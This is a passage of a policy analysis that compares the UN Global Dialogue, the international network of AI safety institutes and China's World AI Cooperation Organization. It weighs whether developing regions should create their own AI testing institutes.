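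The UN Global Dialogue's main product was a summary by its two chairs. The summary does not commit anyone to anything, like the statement India issued when BRICS foreign ministers failed to agree. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the chairs saw agreement in four areas and said that countries need capacity and "not access alone". Participants at a side event in Geneva were more critical. The Global Network Initiative, which helped to organise the event, reports their view that such forums let people exchange ideas but have yet to move from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency" for the communities AI affects.

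The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The panel's next yearly report will inform the session, so a regional group that wants its evidence included has little time left.

### The international network of institutes

The network still has its ten original members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. None of them belongs to BRICS. The British institute describes its work as the science of AI evaluation (AISI, 2026). Members met alongside large machine-learning conferences in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in 2026. They have also run the joint multilingual tests in which Kenya took part.

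These meetings influence how others test AI. The San Diego talks produced a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations, and NIST (2026) notes that the consensus reflected many of the American institute's efforts, such as a draft guide to benchmark testing. Anyone could comment on that draft, but a government outside the network would have been reacting to a text that others had written. NIST also states that the American institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, so other members can hardly treat the network as purely scientific.

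The EU belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes alongside France, one of its own member states. This is a useful precedent for a regional institute. An African or Southeast Asian body could ask for the same arrangement, and Kenya or Singapore would keep its own seat. However, the EU's AI Office has staff and legal powers, and the network's ten members might reasonably expect a new regional body to have testers before they admit it.

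### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO in July 2025 as a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. No country had publicly announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, as The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It commits the organisation to following the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but the organisation is outside the UN system.

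Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Brunei and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China became the first member to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the organisation had 38 founding members and was still in preparation, according to Xinhua.

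At least seven of the ten BRICS members have signed: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and, according to the BRICS Africa Channel, South Africa. India has stayed out. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, suggests that security concerns and India's other alignments may explain this, and warns that India could lose influence over international norms as a result. WAICO would be an awkward place for a BRICS testing body because it would exclude India, the only BRICS member that clearly has an AI safety institute.

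WAICO's mandate is broad. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a telecoms body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists widening access to AI and promoting safe and ethical AI among WAICO's objectives. The Chinese ministry's summary of the agreement does not mention model testing. Guo said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

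China's president, Xi Jinping, has also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If about 130 developing countries shared these equally, each could send seven or eight people a year. That would be a real help to a small country, particularly if some of the courses taught evaluation.

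### What a regional institute would add

The case for a regional institute depends on which of four tasks it takes on, because other bodies already do some of them well.

| Task | Who does it now | What a regional institute would duplicate | What it could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | UN panel | A general report on AI risk | Evidence from its own languages and markets |
| Testing models | National institutes; the network, in occasional joint exercises | Tests for dangerous capabilities in English | Regular tests of products that people in the region use |
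| Setting standards | International standards bodies; the network, on test methods | New general standards | Local versions of tests, and results that all members accept |
| Building capacity | UN agencies, China, universities and, in future, WAICO | General AI courses | Practical training for people who will test models |

A regional body would overlap most with the UN in assessing the science. A BRICS or African panel that wrote its own survey of AI risk would compete with the UN panel for the same experts and mostly cite the same papers. The overlap also weakens the case for the proposed AI Safety and Opportunities Collaborative, the permanent scientific panel based in the Global South, since the UN panel already draws members from every region. The money would be better spent on producing studies for the UN panel to assess. In a submission to the Global Dialogue, the African Observatory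 on Responsible AI asked for the UN process to appraise evidence region by region, including evidence on safety and testing. The panel could do that properly only if researchers in each region had studies to send it.

The largest gap is in testing. Neither UN body tests models, WAICO has no known plan to, and the network has run only occasional exercises, mainly to improve methods. No existing body is responsible for checking every few months whether the products people use in Hausa, Khmer or Amharic have become safer, and a regional institute could take this on.

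The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission already publish AI standards, including the two that Eswatini's centre plans to use. A separate African or ASEAN standard on AI management would give companies another document to comply with and probably wouldn't make anyone safer. It would be more useful for a regional body to decide how an existing test should work in Swahili, or for its members to recognise each other's test results.

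Many organizations already offer AI capacity building, but most courses teach people to build or use AI rather than evaluate it. A regional institute could train evaluators by having them work on its own tests, and WAICO or the UN could pay for the places.

### What governments asked for in September 2026

Leaders and ministers set out what they wanted from AI governance at the UN General Assembly in September. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected the statements of governments outside the Western AI powers and China:

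| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI |
| Pakistan | Slowing frontier AI must not let a few control access to it |
| Barbados | Every state should have the chance to shape the rules |
| South Africa | Africa should have a stake in the rules, given its critical minerals |
| DR Congo | Support for the UN dialogue and a proposed capacity-building fund |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
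| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models and strategy |
| Nigeria | No surrender of its technological future to "paranoia" |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance of harm |

None of these positions is a request for a regional testing institute. In Jahangir and Hendrix's summary, even South Africa's foreign minister, speaking eleven days after Ramaphosa's proposal to BRICS, asked for influence over rules and more technological development in Africa. Most of the others also wanted a say in the rules or a share of the technology. A regional institute would have to show these governments how testing helps them get either. For example, test results could support a government's demand that a supplier fix a product before the government buys it.

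President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called a common legal framework for AI "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster towards a convention. A UN treaty would answer Barbados's demand, since every state could join the negotiations, but it would take years. The General Assembly decided to negotiate a convention on cybercrime in December 2019 and adopted the text in December 2024, and that treaty needs 40 ratifications before it takes effect. An AI convention on the same timetable would not have a text until about 2031, and the models it covered would be very different from today's. Governments could start joint testing in the meantime, and the results would help negotiators write verifiable duties.

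Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan takes calls to slow the development of frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If the leading AI countries agreed to require a licence to train or sell models above some level of capability, companies that already had such models would keep their lead. Those companies and their governments would decide which foreign hospitals and universities could use the models. Pakistan would have no model of its own to restrict, but it might have to pay more for AI or go without.

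The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't justify rejecting every limit. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Pakistanis would be safer if fewer people had it. Pakistan's government needs a way to tell restrictions based on danger from those that protect a company's market. A regional institute could provide that check only if its testers could examine the restricted model, and whoever restricts the model would control that access. Developing countries could therefore make their support for any pacing agreement conditional on access for evaluators from outside the leading AI countries.

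Other governments proposed something closer to Ramaphosa's idea. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards, and urged countries to explore creating an international institution. By Norway's count, 22 leaders supported the appeal at its launch. If such an institution opened, regional institutes could be its local partners, much as Brazil and Argentina's joint nuclear agency works alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency.

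### Joining existing bodies, forming a separate one, or both

The best argument for joining existing bodies is that new organisations often fail. The African Observatory describes African AI projects that "build up, run out of funds, and collapse", after which the next one starts from nothing. It proposes strengthening existing platforms, such as the African Union's development agency and Smart Africa, "rather than creating new regional instruments". But the same submission also identifies an opportunity for a permanent African governance institution, which those platforms could host or governments could create from scratch. The Observatory seems to object to starting again without steady funding, a problem that an institute with a host and several years of funding would largely avoid.

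Joining also depends on whether a body is open to new members. Any UN member can attend the dialogue, and WAICO is looking for members, but the only one of the four bodies that works directly on testing has not grown since 2024.

A separate body could choose its own questions and publish its findings without asking Washington or Beijing. This independence matters because one member of the network openly promotes American interests there, and China sponsors and hosts WAICO. It would particularly suit India, which belongs to neither the network nor WAICO and told the General Assembly that nations should shape their own AI ecosystems. However, the body's testers would miss unpublished lessons from the network's exercises, and developers could more easily dismiss its results if no one else had checked its methods.

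A regional institute that also took part in international bodies could run its own tests and still learn from other institutes, but the meetings would take up staff time. The 2027 calendar already includes the UN dialogue in New York in May and an AI summit in Geneva in June. Britain also plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency, and Japan wants to host a summit. If a government sent two people to six meetings a year, and each meeting took each person two weeks including preparation and travel, that would be 24 weeks of work. This is about 26 per cent of the working time of a country's specialists if it has only two, each working 46 weeks a year, compared with about 4 per cent for a regional institute with 12 staff. The institute's delegation could also report back to every member.

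A regional institute could also run into trouble if its members belong to rival bodies. Public reports and official notices name 22 of WAICO's founding members, none of which belongs to the international network. In ASEAN, Singapore is in the network, while Brunei, Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam have signed up to WAICO. ASEAN AI Safe could pass test methods between the two groups, provided it kept American developers' confidential material separate from that of Chinese developers. Rivalry between the United States and China would make it harder to cooperate on unreleased models than on published tests.

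### Fragmentation and bargaining power

Many people who work on AI governance worry that there are already too many initiatives. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* calls the field "increasingly fragmented and rapidly expanding". Egriselda López, El Salvador's UN ambassador and a co-chair of the Geneva dialogue, presented the dialogue as a universal forum, and Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* lists connecting existing initiatives among the dialogue's aims. Each new body could add its own definitions and tests, and companies could quote whichever result suited them.

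The cost of fragmentation would fall heavily on small companies. Suppose a start-up in Accra sells a clinic assistant in five countries. If each country requires its own full test at $20,000, the start-up pays $100,000. If all five accept one core test and each adds a $3,000 check in a local language, it pays $35,000. These prices are invented, but they illustrate how countries can keep their local checks while sparing companies most of the cost of fragmentation. The African Observatory wants the UN to promote this kind of interoperability, because incompatible rules would hold back African businesses trying to expand across borders.

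Whether a regional institute makes fragmentation worse depends on what would happen without it. A single global system of testing would be less fragmented, but none exists. Without a regional institute, some countries would probably write their own rules and many others would copy foreign ones. Okolo and Raji describe how EU rules spread abroad through the "Brussels effect" and cite critics who fear that these rules fit poorly in countries with different economies and less capacity to enforce them. One shared approach for 11 or 55 countries would be simpler than this mix of rules, even if it differed somewhat from Europe's.

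Supporters of regional groups also argue that small states get little from universal forums unless they arrive with allies. Climate talks support this argument. Low-lying island states, few of which could have influenced the negotiations alone, campaigned together for years to limit global warming to 1.5°C, and the 2015 Paris Agreement included that limit as a goal. Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 members, or 28 per cent of the votes in the General Assembly. The African Observatory suggests that states bring regional positions to the UN, which could then combine them.

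Developers care less about votes than about customers and the law, so a regional group would need to offer or withhold something they want, such as government contracts across several countries. It would also have to agree on a position first. In a speech in September, Nigeria rejected "paranoia" about AI, while Ramaphosa had just asked for mandatory incident reporting and stronger safeguards. Argentina opposes early regulation, while Brazil's Senate has approved an AI bill with powers to audit and punish. A common position that covered such differences might be too vague to bargain with. Small countries could also end up dominated by a large neighbour instead of distant powers, unless the group gave them equal votes.

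Groups that agree on a narrow request have better prospects. For example, Kenya belongs to the network and Tanzania has signed up to WAICO, but both have millions of Swahili speakers who use the same chatbots. The two governments could write one Swahili safety test, publish the method, and ask every developer that sells in East Africa to report its score. Kenya could then present the test to the network, and Tanzania could present it to WAICO.
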